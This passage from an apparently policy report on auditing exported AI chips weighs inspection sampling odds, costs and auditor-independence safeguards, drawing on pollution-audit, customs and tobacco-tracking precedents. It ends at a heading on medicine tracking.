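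Even that assumes each visit has an independent chance of detecting the replicas. If the inspectors missed them because they didn't know how to test a server, they would probably miss them next time too. Suppose that half of all replicas are good enough to fool every inspector. The overall chance of detection could then never exceed 50%, however many visits BIS required. In the 442-site plan, the chance falls to about 48% whether or not visits are independent, because no site is visited twice.

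Inspectors who open only a few servers could also miss the replicas at a site they visit. A site with 7,100 chips has about 890 eight-chip servers. If 74 of them are replicas, the number of servers that reached China in the Taiwanese case, an inspector who opens 20 at random has an 83% chance of opening at least one replica. Over six months of visits to 140 such sites, the chance of detection is 92%, assuming that the inspector recognises any replica once it is open. If just one server is a replica, the chance over the same period is less than 7%.

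Attestation, the cryptographic check of a chip's identity, would remove most of that loss where the hardware supports it. For older chips, BIS should read "a random chip's diversion" as the diversion of dozens of servers or more, because an auditor could find a single empty slot by counting but would rarely find a single good replica.

### Sampling chips instead of sites

Drawing on CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Avellar describes a way to sample the chips directly. BIS or an auditor would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and tell the owners to send those chips within 24 to 48 hours to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chips and return them. The deadline is short so that an owner who has sent its chips abroad will struggle to get them back in time.

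The number of requests depends on what fraction of the chips is missing. If 1% of a million chips have been diverted, 299 random requests have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are missing, it takes about 3,000. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) uses the same logic for an AI treaty. It assumes a deliberately high total of 2.5 billion chips and a violation involving 10,000 to 100,000 of them, so inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection.

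Because auditors would sample individual chips, it doesn't matter whether the missing ones were in one large data centre or a thousand small offices. The inspections would also cause little disruption. Six hundred requests a year would affect 0.06% of a million chips. By comparison, Avellar cites a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults.

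The weak points are the registry, which doesn't exist, and the handling of chips at the embassy, where staff would need secure storage and enough training to notice a replica or a genuine chip with another chip's serial number. Avellar suggests starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. An unanswered request would prove little by itself, so an inspector would still have to visit in person.

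### What $3,000 would buy

The proposal's figures work out to just under $3,000 per inspection, which is $2.5 million divided by 840 inspections a year (70 a month). If $2.5 million is 0.005% of the purchase value, a million chips cost $50 billion, or $50,000 each. That price is reasonable for recent chips, since an American buyer pays around half a million dollars for a server with eight B300s.

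The proposal's $3,000 is harder to believe as an average. As a rough illustration, suppose an inspector costs $1,000 a day. A local inspector who spent one day at the data centre and another on the papers would cost a little over $2,000. Two specialists who flew in and spent eight working days between them on travel, testing and the report would cost $8,000, or perhaps $11,000 with flights and hotels. An inspection company with an office in Kuala Lumpur could meet the proposal's price in much of Malaysia, but probably not at an isolated site that needs someone who understands firmware.

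Inspections could cost more than Grunewald and Aarne estimate, because the number of sites and the price of a visit could both turn out higher, although they call their estimate an upper bound on the grounds that auditors would have a reason to find cheaper methods. This uncertainty hardly matters for large data centres, because 840 visits at $11,000 each would cost $9.2 million a year, or less than 0.02% of what the chips cost.

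The operator also loses some income. If an inspector takes 20 servers out of use for an hour, and their 160 chips would each have earned $3 an hour, the loss is $480.

Avellar nonetheless calls on-site inspections costly and recommends keeping them for high-risk exports. The two papers are compatible, because a visit is expensive next to a video call and cheap next to $350 million worth of chips. The comparison changes when the site is small:

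| Site | Purchase price of the chips | Six visits a year at $3,000 | Yearly cost as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,100 chips | $355 million | $18,000 | 0.005% |
| 750 chips | $37.5 million | $18,000 | 0.05% |
| 100 chips | $5 million | $18,000 | 0.4% |
| 8 chips | $400,000 | $18,000 | 4.5% |

A university with one server would resent paying 4.5% of the server's price every year to prove it still had it. BIS could exempt small buyers, but then a smuggler could split an order among a dozen small companies. It would be better to use return requests and remote location checks for small sites, and send an inspector only when an owner failed one. Even if inspectors visited every small site, the bill for a million chips in groups of 100 would be about 0.36% of the chips' price, which is noticeable but probably much less than a smuggler's profit margin.

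### Ten million chips

If everything grows in proportion, ten million chips would need 700 inspections a month. That is 8,400 a year, more than five times the number of end-use checks BIS now makes for all controlled goods. At $3,000 each, they would cost $25 million a year. For comparison, Avellar reports that the Trump administration requested $450 million for all of BIS for fiscal 2027. If a team of two inspectors could make 100 visits a year, the industry would need 168 inspectors.

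The number of visits needed depends on the number of sites, though, and companies may put more chips into the same buildings. If every site became ten times larger and no new ones opened, 840 visits a year would still give the same chance of visiting a given site, but each visit would take longer. If the chips instead went to many small new customers, 8,400 visits would be too few.

Grunewald and Aarne argue that their programme would grow with the market, because more exports would mean more paying clients. That is true of the auditors, but BIS, which would have to act on their findings, would not grow in the same way. In the inspector general's sample of checks related to Russia and Belarus, 132 of 676 were unfavourable or impossible to complete. At the same rate, 8,400 inspections would produce about 1,640 cases a year, or 117 for each member of a 14-person team. The real rate may well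 be lower for chips, since most large data centres have no reason to hide anything. Still, a team that size could not investigate two new cases per person every week, some of which would involve shell companies in several countries.

Remote checks would be cheaper to expand than inspections. Avellar puts the cost of developing firmware to measure distance by signal delay at under $1 million, and the cost of running a network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For one million chips, the network would cost at least as much as the proposed inspections. For ten million, it would cost between a tenth and half as much, if the same landmarks could serve all the chips.

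### Adding the factories and warehouses

All of these figures are for audits of importers, which begin after export. Such an audit would not detect a factory manager who records working modules as scrap, because no importer was expecting those modules. A duty on importers also does not cover a sale between a server maker and a buyer in the same country.

The earlier stages involve fewer sites, but auditors would need to visit them more often, since rejects and finished servers don't stay there for long. A plant could lock its rejects in a cage and destroy them once a week with an auditor watching. The following budget uses invented numbers of sites and the same $3,000 a visit:

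| Stage | Sites | Frequency | Visits a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, testing and packaging | 20 | Weekly | 1,040 | $3.1 million |
| Module and server assembly | 40 | Every two weeks | 1,040 | $3.1 million |
| Distributors' and repair firms' warehouses | 150 | Monthly | 1,800 | $5.4 million |
| Total | 210 | | 3,880 | $11.6 million |

This is nearly five times the $2.5 million for inspecting data centres with a million chips. However, the cost would rise slowly with output, because a busier factory is still one site. With ten million chips in circulation, auditing the earlier stages would cost less than half as much as auditing the data centres. If every visit needed two specialists from abroad, at $11,000, the total for the earlier stages would be about $43 million, which is still under 0.01% of the price of ten million chips.

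The estimate for warehouses is the least certain. Avellar names three major distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but describes the resellers below them as numerous small firms all over the world. The paper concludes that following every chip through this network would not be feasible, and proposes limiting document checks to direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries. That would leave out many of the intermediaries that smugglers use.

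Sellers don't reliably fill this gap. *3rd Party Audit Tactics To Improve Export Control Compliance* (2025), by the consulting firm Secretariat, reports that some large semiconductor makers don't audit their distributors every year, and that some never do. A registry would make the job more manageable by letting auditors identify the resellers that hold restricted chips. If those resellers had 1,500 warehouses instead of 150, monthly visits would cost $54 million a year, and inspecting the busiest and newest warehouses would make more sense than visiting them all.

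## What keeps an auditor honest when the audited firm pays?

More inspections help only if auditors report what they find. In most audit markets, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire them, so auditors soon learn that reporting problems can lose them clients. A data-centre operator with 100 missing servers could replace an auditor that counted properly with one that didn't, without bribing anyone.

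Grunewald's proposal creates a conflict of interest because importers would hire their own auditors. BIS could punish bad auditors, but only if it caught them. In India's pollution audits, which provide the best evidence on this question, the threat of punishment did not keep auditors honest.

### What formal independence requires

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for organisations that inspect goods or sites, sorted these inspection bodies into three types. A Type A body is a third party. A Type B body is a separate unit within a company that inspects only for that company. A Type C body also has ties to the goods, but it may inspect for outsiders if it keeps its inspectors separate from its other business. By these definitions, an NVIDIA team that inspected only NVIDIA's warehouses could be Type B, and one that sold inspections to NVIDIA's customers could at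 best be Type C.

The new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 keeps Type A and merges the other two types into "Type non-A", according to iTeh Standards' summary of the final draft, *FprEN ISO/IEC 17020* (2025). The Australian accreditation body NATA marks the change to the independence clause as major in its *Specific Accreditation Guidance ISO IEC 17020 2026 Gap Analysis* (2026).

European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, says that a Type A body and its staff may not design, manufacture, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items they inspect. That excludes chipmakers, distributors and the contractors who repair a data centre's servers. An accounting firm that rented computing power from a data centre it inspected might count as a user.

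The rules for Type A auditors do not prohibit taking a fee from the company being inspected, so a Type A auditor can still depend on its client for next year's income.

Whoever runs an inspection scheme decides which types of inspection body it will accept, as European Accreditation notes, so BIS would have to require Type A explicitly. Accreditation bodies then check whether an applicant qualifies. PJLA's *LF-56-Inspection* (2016), an American accreditor's checklist, covers the standard clause by clause, including whether a third-party body meets the Type A requirements. An assessor can find a shared owner or a repair contract this way. Lenient reports are harder to detect, because somebody has to repeat the inspection to tell them from honest ones.

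### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required environmental audits at highly polluting plants since 1996. The rules were strict on paper. The state regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

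But the plants chose and paid their auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and they chose about half at random for two years of reformed audits:

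- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever it reported.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The quarter of auditors whose readings differed most from the repeats received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

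Near the end, the engineers also took repeat readings at plants in the ordinary system, without warning their auditors. About 29% of the auditors' readings there had falsely shown a pollutant within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just under the limit.

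The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Several firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the reformed plants, so better auditors joining the reformed system can't explain the drop.

Pollution also fell at plants under the reformed audits, where average readings about six months after the last audits were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. The drop came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which mostly reserved closures and power cuts for extreme violations. Chip smugglers might likewise ignore an honest auditor if BIS rarely acted on the auditor's reports.

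The experiment can't show which of the reforms mattered most. Random assignment, pooled pay and repeat checks began together at the same plants. Pay for accuracy was added a year later, and the pollution levels that auditors reported then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They argue, plausibly but without testing it, that each part would be weak alone. Auditors could pocket higher pay without doing better work if nobody checked it. Without random assignment, they could still win clients by being known as lenient, even with repeat checks. And an assigned auditor can't take proper readings for a fee that doesn't cover them.

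Grunewald's scheme looks more like Gujarat's old system than the reformed one, because the audited company still hires the auditor. BIS's approval of audit plans wouldn't change that, since an auditor can leave out what it finds even when the plan is good.

Paying auditors for accuracy would work badly for chips. Pollution violations were common in Gujarat, so the engineers' repeat checks soon contradicted an auditor who invented good results. If only 1% of data centres have missing servers, an auditor who reports "all present" without visiting will agree with 99% of repeat checks and earn the bonus.

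Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical remedy, proposed by Rahman, in which the employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. BIS could put a few false serial numbers in the auditor's list. An inspector who copied the list instead of scanning the racks would fail to report the mismatches. This would catch laziness but not collusion, since a dishonest operator knows its real serial numbers and could point out the false ones to the inspector.

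More than a quarter of plants in both groups filed no audit in the first year, even though the official penalty was closure. For chips, BIS could require a current audit report before each further shipment to a buyer.

### When governments hired the inspectors

Since 1985, dozens of developing countries have also hired private companies directly to inspect imports before they leave the country of origin, because importers were understating the value of goods and customs officers were taking bribes to ignore it. In these "preshipment inspection" programmes, the inspectors send the government their own assessment of what each shipment contains and is worth, and customs officers still collect the duty. The government pays the inspectors in most programmes, and importers pay them in some.

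*Integrity for Hire* (Yang, 2008) compared countries' finances before and after they adopted such a programme. Import duty revenue rose by 15–30% over the first five years, and the increase was 2.6 times the programme's cost. Other tax revenue didn't change appreciably, so a general improvement in tax collection is unlikely to explain the rise. But countries chose when to start, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide.

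Results for individual countries are less encouraging. Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga (2006), in *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption*, found that preshipment inspection reduced the understating of values in the Philippines but increased it in Argentina and Indonesia. They had found no significant effect in Indonesia in an earlier version of the study, so that result depends on the analysis. In their theoretical model, too, inspection can either reduce or increase fraud. According to a World Bank paper, *Do Private Inspection Programs Affect Trade Facilitation?* (2012), earlier research found little effect on revenue or corruption.

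Importers can get around honest inspectors, as they did in the Philippines. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, studied a period when the country inspected imports from only nine Asian countries and exempted shipments worth less than $5,000. Importers split their goods into small batches or understated their value to stay below the threshold. In 1990 the government lowered the threshold to $2,500 and then to $500.

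The share of imports from the nine countries that arrived in shipments worth $500 to $5,000 fell from 5.1% to 3.7%. But the share going to export processing zones, where goods were exempt from duty and inspection, rose from 4.9% to 9.1%. The zones' share of imports from other countries, which nobody inspected, rose only from 5.2% to 5.7%. Some firms may have moved into the zones legally, but local informants also told Yang that importers were diverting goods from the zones into the domestic market.

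Yang could not rule out that total duty avoidance stayed the same. The government probably lost money, about $36.8 million net over 15 months by his estimate, because it lost duties on goods that moved to duty-free zones and paid at least $225 for every extra inspection. This is consistent with the finding that importers in the Philippines understated values less, since an importer who uses a duty-free zone has no reason to lie about value.

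More goods moved to the zones when tariffs were higher and trade volumes larger, which suggests that setting up in a zone was expensive but profitable at scale. Smuggling AI servers is profitable enough to justify high setup costs. If BIS audited only shipments of more than 100 chips, or exempted companies with American headquarters, smugglers would have reason to split their orders or find a partner with an American parent. Honest auditors could then correctly report that all the chips they audited were present, while smugglers diverted chips that were exempt from auditing.

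### Why some factory auditors find more

Clothing and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, when someone on the audit team had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

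Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, adds that one large auditing firm did all the audits, in 66 countries between 2004 and 2006. That makes them easier to compare, but nobody repeated the visits to see which teams were right. Factories may have fixed some problems before a second visit, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from those that don't. The results fit the Gujarat findings on payment and add a reason to worry about familiarity and poor training.

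### Choosing rules for chip auditors

The table compares seven possible rules by how well they would resist bribery and how they would work if only a few firms could do the audits.

| Rule | Effect on bribery | If few firms have the skill |
|---|---|---|
| BIS assigns the auditor at random | A buyer can't arrange a friendly auditor in advance | Still useful with four or five firms |
| A common pool pays | Ends the commercial reward for leniency, but not secret payments | A guaranteed fee may attract new firms |
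| Inspectors rotate | Makes long-term arrangements harder | Easier to rotate people than firms |
| A second team repeats some checks | Raises the risk of exposure | The team must come from outside the audit firms |
| Auditors are liable for false reports | Raises the cost of exposure | Firms may leave if the liability is too broad |
| The law protects whistleblowers | Can expose bribes that repeat checks miss | Especially important, as there are few other employers |
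| Auditors can't sell clients other services | Closes a way to disguise a bribe | A broad ban could disqualify most candidates |

Random assignment matters more if auditors visit a site repeatedly. Suppose there are five accredited firms and BIS picks one at random for each visit. The same firm would make three visits in a row only 1 time in 25, so a smuggler who needed three false reports would almost always have to corrupt at least two firms.

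Whoever makes the draw can also be corrupt. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2020), in *Technology (Ab)use and Corruption in Customs*, studied Madagascar's main port, where a computer system was supposed to assign customs inspectors randomly, with some allowance for workload. In 9.7% of cases the assignment broke the rules, and certain inspectors were repeatedly paired with the same import brokers. The researchers did not observe any bribes, but these inspectors cleared the brokers' goods faster and reported less fraud. When management gave the draw to an outside organisation, the irregular pairings almost disappeared. A few months later, customs IT staff got around this by withholding 7.2% of import declarations from the draw.

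BIS could guard against both tricks. It should compare the list of sites in the draw with the list in the chip registry, so that nobody can leave one out unnoticed. It should also check whether any audit firm is paired with the same company improbably often. With five firms and 100 visits to one company's sites, each firm should make about 20 visits, with a standard deviation of four. A count of 35 would need an explanation.

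At Grunewald's price, a pool would cost buyers only about $2.50 per chip per year. BIS could collect this as a flat fee and pay auditors by the visit, at a rate that covers the cost of the work. Large or remote sites would need a higher rate, or auditors would hurry through them.

Paying auditors well isn't enough to keep them honest, because a smuggler can offer more. The alleged profit on the 74 servers that reached China in the Taiwanese case was $21.2 million, more than eight times the yearly audit fees for a million chips. A small firm that only audited chips might rationally accept a large enough share of that profit as a bribe and then close. A company such as SGS has more to lose because its other inspection business depends on its reputation. Duflo and colleagues note that reputation can work better in a concentrated market, but that American experience shows it isn't reliable without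 regulatory oversight.

Rechecking 20% of the 840 yearly visits would add 168 visits. At $3,000 each, they would cost about $500,000 a year and raise the fee to $3 a chip. In Gujarat, the engineers who did the rechecks came from colleges that would never audit the same plants, so they had no clients there to please. BIS could have its own officers or university hardware specialists recheck the chip audits.

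The two counts may differ innocently because an operator has moved servers since the first visit, so the second team should start from the auditor's count and adjust it for transfers in the ledger. The second check also has to come soon after the first, because a smuggler who pays an auditor to overlook missing servers in March could borrow genuine ones by June.

If repeat checks expose one false report in five, an inspector who cares only about money will accept any bribe larger than a fifth of what they would lose if exposed. To deter a $100,000 bribe, that loss must be more than $500,000. Losing a career may cost an inspector that much, but losing the fee for one visit would not.

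BIS should make the penalty for a false report much larger than its payment for a true one, and should hold both the inspector and the audit firm responsible. But it shouldn't make auditors pay for every stolen chip, because a careful inspector can miss a good replica. Few audit firms would accept that risk at a 10,000-chip site worth $500 million for a few thousand dollars a visit. Liability should depend on whether the auditor did the tests in its plan and reported the results truthfully. Auditors would also need protection from lawsuits by importers when a suspicion they reported in good faith turned out to be wrong.

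**Rotation.** Gujarat's three-year limit evidently didn't prevent false reports, since plants could replace one lenient auditor with another. Rotation is more useful when someone other than the audited firm picks the replacement. But each new team has to learn the site, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better in complex work such as financial auditing.

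Chip auditing might not support many firms. At 100 visits a year for each pair of inspectors, a million chips would need only about 17 inspectors, or three or four at each of five firms. BIS could let one firm keep a site for a year or two but require different inspectors at each visit, with at least one experienced person on every team. That would address familiarity within the team, but not a corrupt manager who assigns the inspectors. For high-risk sites, a fresh draw for every visit is worth the extra time.

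An importer that can't influence the audit fee could still offer the auditor a large consulting contract. American law restricts which other services auditors can sell to the public companies they audit. A similar rule for chip auditors should at least forbid them from advising the firms they audit on export compliance, since they would then be inspecting their own work.

A wider ban could backfire when there are only five firms. An importer could hire the three strictest for unrelated consulting, which would disqualify them and leave only the other two in the draw. BIS could prevent this by making firms give up consulting for all restricted-chip buyers before accrediting them. Big accounting firms might refuse, because consulting for cloud companies is worth much more to them than a share of a $2.5 million audit market. Inspection companies would probably give up less.

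According to Human Rights Watch, some factory auditors said they had been asked to delete findings, or to pass on serious ones orally or in separate emails instead of in the report. A chip auditor's managers could ask the same. To prevent this, inspectors could send their scans, test results and photographs to BIS from the site, before their employer or the client had seen them. BIS could then compare the final report with the original scans to check whether it left out a missing server.

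An inspector who reports a bribe risks losing one of perhaps 17 jobs in the field, so BIS would need to offer a confidential channel and penalise firms that retaliate. The new ISO standard helps a little, since NATA notes that inspection bodies must keep information from complainants confidential unless the source agrees to release it. But staff must also keep everything they learn during an inspection confidential. The licence should state that this duty doesn't apply to reports to BIS, or an employer could use it to silence inspectors.

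### Could chipmakers do the auditing?

Grunewald would allow manufacturers to apply for accreditation, and they have skills that other candidates lack. NVIDIA's engineers can recognise a replica, read a chip's firmware and interpret an odd attestation result, and some of them already visit customers. Using them would be quick and would ease the shortage of inspectors.

But a chipmaker earns far more from selling chips than it could from auditing them. One eight-chip server brings in more than 100 times as much as an inspection. A report that a customer has diverted its servers could end sales to that customer and raise questions about why the manufacturer approved them. Paying the manufacturer from a pool wouldn't remove this conflict, because the money at stake comes from chip sales, not the audit fee. Random assignment wouldn't help much either when one company made most of the chips. The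 Taiwanese indictment alleges that an NVIDIA manager helped a buyer get through the company's own inspection.

One chipmaker could audit another's customers. AMD, for example, has no reason to protect NVIDIA's sales, but it would learn who buys NVIDIA's chips and how many. It could also gain from making those customers look suspicious.

BIS should exclude chipmakers from accreditation but still use their expertise. It could require them to train auditors, supply test software and reference values, and report any failed identity check to the auditor and BIS at the same time. A chipmaker's engineer could also join a difficult inspection, as long as the independent inspector chose the servers, kept the raw results and wrote the report.

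## What do tobacco and medicines show about keeping tracking out of manufacturers' hands?

Cigarette tracking is the closest precedent for a chip-tracking system that manufacturers don't control. A World Health Organization (WHO) treaty bars governments from delegating their tracking duties to the tobacco industry, and since 2019 the European Union has used outside companies to help track individual packs. Medicine makers, by contrast, keep or help manage most of the records on their own products. The tobacco case is good evidence that manufacturers will fight for control of a tracking system, but only weak evidence that taking control away from them reduces smuggling.

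### Why the tobacco treaty excludes the industry

A cigarette maker earns its money when it sells to a distributor, even if the distributor then sells to smugglers. Smuggling can also increase the maker's sales, because untaxed cigarettes are cheaper and people buy more of them. *Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system* (Gilmore, Gallagher and Rowell, 2018) cites an estimate that a third of the world's cigarette exports ended up on the illicit market in the 1990s. It also cites company documents that revealed the big manufacturers' involvement. Between 2008 and 2010, Canada's four major tobacco companies pleaded guilty to smuggling and were fined a total of C$1.7 billion.

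Chipmakers also make their money at the first sale, wherever the chips end up. The comparison ends there, since neither the American nor the Taiwanese prosecutors have charged NVIDIA itself.

Governments adopted the WHO's Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products in 2012, and it came into force in 2018. The Republic of Vanuatu's *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products (Ratification) Act* (2019) includes the full text. Article 8 requires each government to set up a tracking system that it controls and to make manufacturers put a unique, secure marking on every pack. Officials must be able to use the marking to find the factory, machine and shift that made the pack. It must also lead them to the intended market, any known later buyers, and the invoice and payment records of the first customer outside the manufacturer's group.

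Under Article 8, a government's obligations also "shall not be performed by or delegated to the tobacco industry", and officials may deal with the industry only as far as the system strictly requires. But governments may make the industry pay all the costs.

It is less clear which tasks count as the government's obligations. Under the treaty, governments must *require* markings and records, so a manufacturer that prints a code on its own packs is arguably just obeying the law. Choosing the company that stores the records looks more like a government task, because whoever chooses can influence how the system works. Much of the later argument about the EU system is about such cases.

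The treaty also called for a global information point to be set up within five years of the treaty taking effect, so that governments could request each other's records. According to the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Collection of Information on Tracking and Tracing Systems*, a working group was still developing the technical specifications after a meeting in November 2022, less than a year before the deadline.

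### The fight over Codentify

Philip Morris International (PMI) already had its own tracking system, Codentify, which it began patenting in 2004. Equipment on the production line prints a 12-character code on each pack, generated with an encrypted signature from details such as the line and the time of production. An official can enter the code to check whether it is valid. But the pack has no physical security feature linked to the code, such as a hologram or special ink, so a counterfeiter can copy a valid code onto a fake.

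In 2010, while governments were negotiating the treaty, PMI licensed Codentify for free to its three main competitors. The four companies then promoted it to governments together. Gilmore and colleagues reconstructed the campaign from leaked documents, patents and trademark filings. The companies' agreement stressed the need to tell officials that an independent organisation would run the system. The documents suggest that the companies had already picked two candidates for the job.

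When Kenya's tax authority invited bids for a tracking system in 2012, for example, British American Tobacco (BAT) worked through FractureCode, a Danish company that offered Codentify, instead of bidding itself. According to emails that Gilmore and colleagues found, BAT bought the tender documents for FractureCode, arranged a consultant to represent it, and drafted a letter of protest for it to send to the tax authority. The Danish embassy also lobbied for FractureCode, though it may not have known about BAT's role. Kenya chose SICPA, a rival company that makes secure tax stamps.

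In June 2016, three weeks before the EU ratified the treaty, the companies' association announced that it had sold Codentify to a new firm called Inexto, reportedly for one Swiss franc. Inexto's managing director had spent 14 years at PMI, and he and two other senior staff had helped invent Codentify. A PMI spokesperson said Codentify now complied with the WHO's tobacco rules.

The documents are strong evidence that the industry tried to keep control while appearing to give it up, but they don't show that industry control made Codentify ineffective. Gilmore and colleagues argue that either industry control or inadequate technology made it ineffective, because the big companies' own brands still made up around two-thirds of illicit cigarettes after Codentify had spread to more than 100 countries. But no government ran Codentify independently for comparison, and genuine cigarettes can reach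 smugglers without the manufacturer's help. KPMG, a consultancy paid by the industry, estimated that the big companies' share of illicit cigarettes in the EU fell from 89% in 2007 to 58% in 2016. Gilmore and colleagues distrust these figures, partly because KPMG had misclassified one of the big companies' brands.

In Kenya, legal sales of cigarettes and cigars rose by 49% and tobacco tax revenue by 20% between 2013 and 2015, after SICPA's system was in place, according to government figures. This is encouraging, but without a similar country that made no change to compare with, it is hard to say how much of the rise the system caused.

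### How the EU divides the work

The EU wrote its own rules into Directive 2014/40/EU, its main tobacco law. The system began with cigarettes and rolling tobacco in 2019, and has covered all tobacco products since May 2024. It gives several separate organisations a part in following each pack:

1. **Issuing the code.** Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/574* (2018), each member state appoints an "ID issuer" to generate the codes. The manufacturer has to request them, so the issuer knows how many it has received.
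2. **Marking the pack.** The manufacturer prints the code on its own production line. An independent company supplies an anti-tampering device that protects the record of which codes the line has applied.
3. **Recording movements.** Every firm from the manufacturer to the last wholesaler records when packs arrive and leave, and when they move from one vehicle to another. The firm can scan a carton or pallet instead of each pack, provided the record still shows which packs are inside.
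4. **Storing the data.** Each manufacturer hires an outside company to run a "primary repository" for the data on its products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must approve the company. The Commission also appoints the operator of a secondary repository, which holds a copy of everything and gives national authorities access.
5. **Auditing the storage.** An external auditor monitors the company that runs the primary repository, and reports each year to the Commission and the national authorities. The manufacturer proposes and pays the auditor, and the Commission approves it.

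The last scan comes before the packs reach the "first retail outlet", so nobody scans them when a smoker buys them. The European Commission's *Q&A* on the system defines this outlet as the physical place where the goods first go on sale, which can be a vending machine.

Article 35 of the implementing regulation requires the ID issuers, storage companies, suppliers of anti-tampering devices and their subcontractors to be independent of the tobacco industry. The industry must not control a company's structure or decisions. The company should have earned less than 10% of its turnover from the tobacco sector in the two years before its appointment, and should earn no more than 20% in any later year. Its managers must not have been part of the tobacco industry's company structures in the past five years, and must have no financial interest in the industry, including through close family. The Commission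 can revoke its approval of a storage company that proves unsuitable (European Commission, 2018).

These tests are stricter than the ISO rules for independent inspection bodies, which don't cap how much of an inspector's income comes from one industry. The external auditor is a weaker safeguard because, as in Grunewald's scheme, the regulator approves it but the company with something to hide pays it. Gujarat's pollution audits show the danger of that arrangement. The tobacco auditor also has a much narrower task than a chip auditor would, since it checks whether anyone has misused the database but doesn't visit warehouses to count cigarettes.

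### Has EU tracking reduced smuggling?

The Commission's April 2026 evaluation of its tobacco laws found "no significant change in the post-2019 slope in illicit trade", according to Ward in *ITSA Calls for Reform as EU Reviews Tobacco Traceability System*. Illicit trade had been falling before the tracking system started and kept falling at about the same rate afterwards. The Commission concluded that tracking had probably helped to maintain the decline.

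That conclusion is generous, because we would also expect an unchanged trend if tracking had done nothing. Smuggling might otherwise have increased, for instance because of higher taxes, but showing this would require a comparison with similar countries that had no tracking system.

The European Court of Auditors' *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (2026) found that the Commission had no reliable estimate of the size of the illicit market. Seizures are a bad substitute because they depend on how hard customs officers look. Only four of the member states that answered the auditors' survey had official data for estimating their own markets. Others relied on industry-funded studies such as KPMG's annual report, which PMI commissions.

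KPMG estimates that people in the EU consumed 42 billion illicit cigarettes in 2025, 7% more than in 2024 and about a tenth of all consumption (Schröter, 2026). PMI has an interest in high estimates, since the industry uses smuggling to argue against taxes and regulation.

Even if KPMG's totals are too high, its breakdown suggests a limit to what tracking can do. Ward reports that KPMG's estimate for counterfeits rose from 15.3 billion cigarettes to 18.3 billion in a year, an increase about as large as that of the whole illicit market. Counterfeiters don't request codes from an ID issuer or report to a repository, so their goods are outside the system from the start.

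The European Court of Auditors likewise found that illegal production had grown, with factories discovered in almost all member states. A typical factory runs for two to four months and recovers its costs within weeks. EU traceability rules don't cover the raw tobacco and machines these factories need.

Tracking data are also useful only if someone acts on them. The court's auditors examined 40 seizures in four countries and found that officials had cooperated with another member state in only 14. Some of the others may not have required cooperation, but customs officers in all four countries asked for faster information exchange across borders.

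### Where the EU system still depends on the industry

Tobacco companies still choose and pay their storage providers, subject to the Commission's approval. The International Tax Stamp, Authentication and Traceability Association (ITSA) argues that arrangements like this make the system too dependent on the industry to satisfy the WHO treaty, and that governments should take over the main responsibilities. ITSA's members sell competing technology, so they would benefit from this change. But public health groups such as Smoke Free Partnership also want a system fully independent of the industry.

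Besides the tracking code, each pack must carry a tamper-proof security feature with visible and invisible elements (European Commission, 2018). ITSA also complains that separating this feature from the code weakens enforcement and makes the system rely too much on honest reporting. A chip registry that relied on printed serial numbers would have the same problem.

Checking independence takes a lot of work. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive* (2026) describes the tracking system as taking a great deal of the Commission's resources, since it has to vet each proposed storage company, keep checking suppliers and their subcontractors, and supervise the contract for the secondary repository. In 2018, Gilmore and colleagues warned against definitions of independence that force officials to search patent registers and trace companies' income. They recommended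 assuming that the industry is still involved in any system built on technology it owns or used to own.

Manufacturers can also influence enforcement from outside the tracking system. The European Court of Auditors found that about half of the member states had voluntary agreements with tobacco manufacturers to cooperate against smuggling. Customs authorities in the four countries it visited didn't know what their own governments' agreements contained. They valued the manufacturers' help in recognising fakes, but the court warned that such agreements could bias enforcement towards the issues that manufacturers emphasise. BIS would run the same risk if it relied on chipmakers for tips about which buyers to investigate.

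Agence Europe's *Tobacco control framework must evolve to respond to market developments* lists stronger traceability among the Commission's priorities for revising its tobacco laws. The Commission planned to propose the changes by the end of 2026.

### Why medicine makers keep their own records

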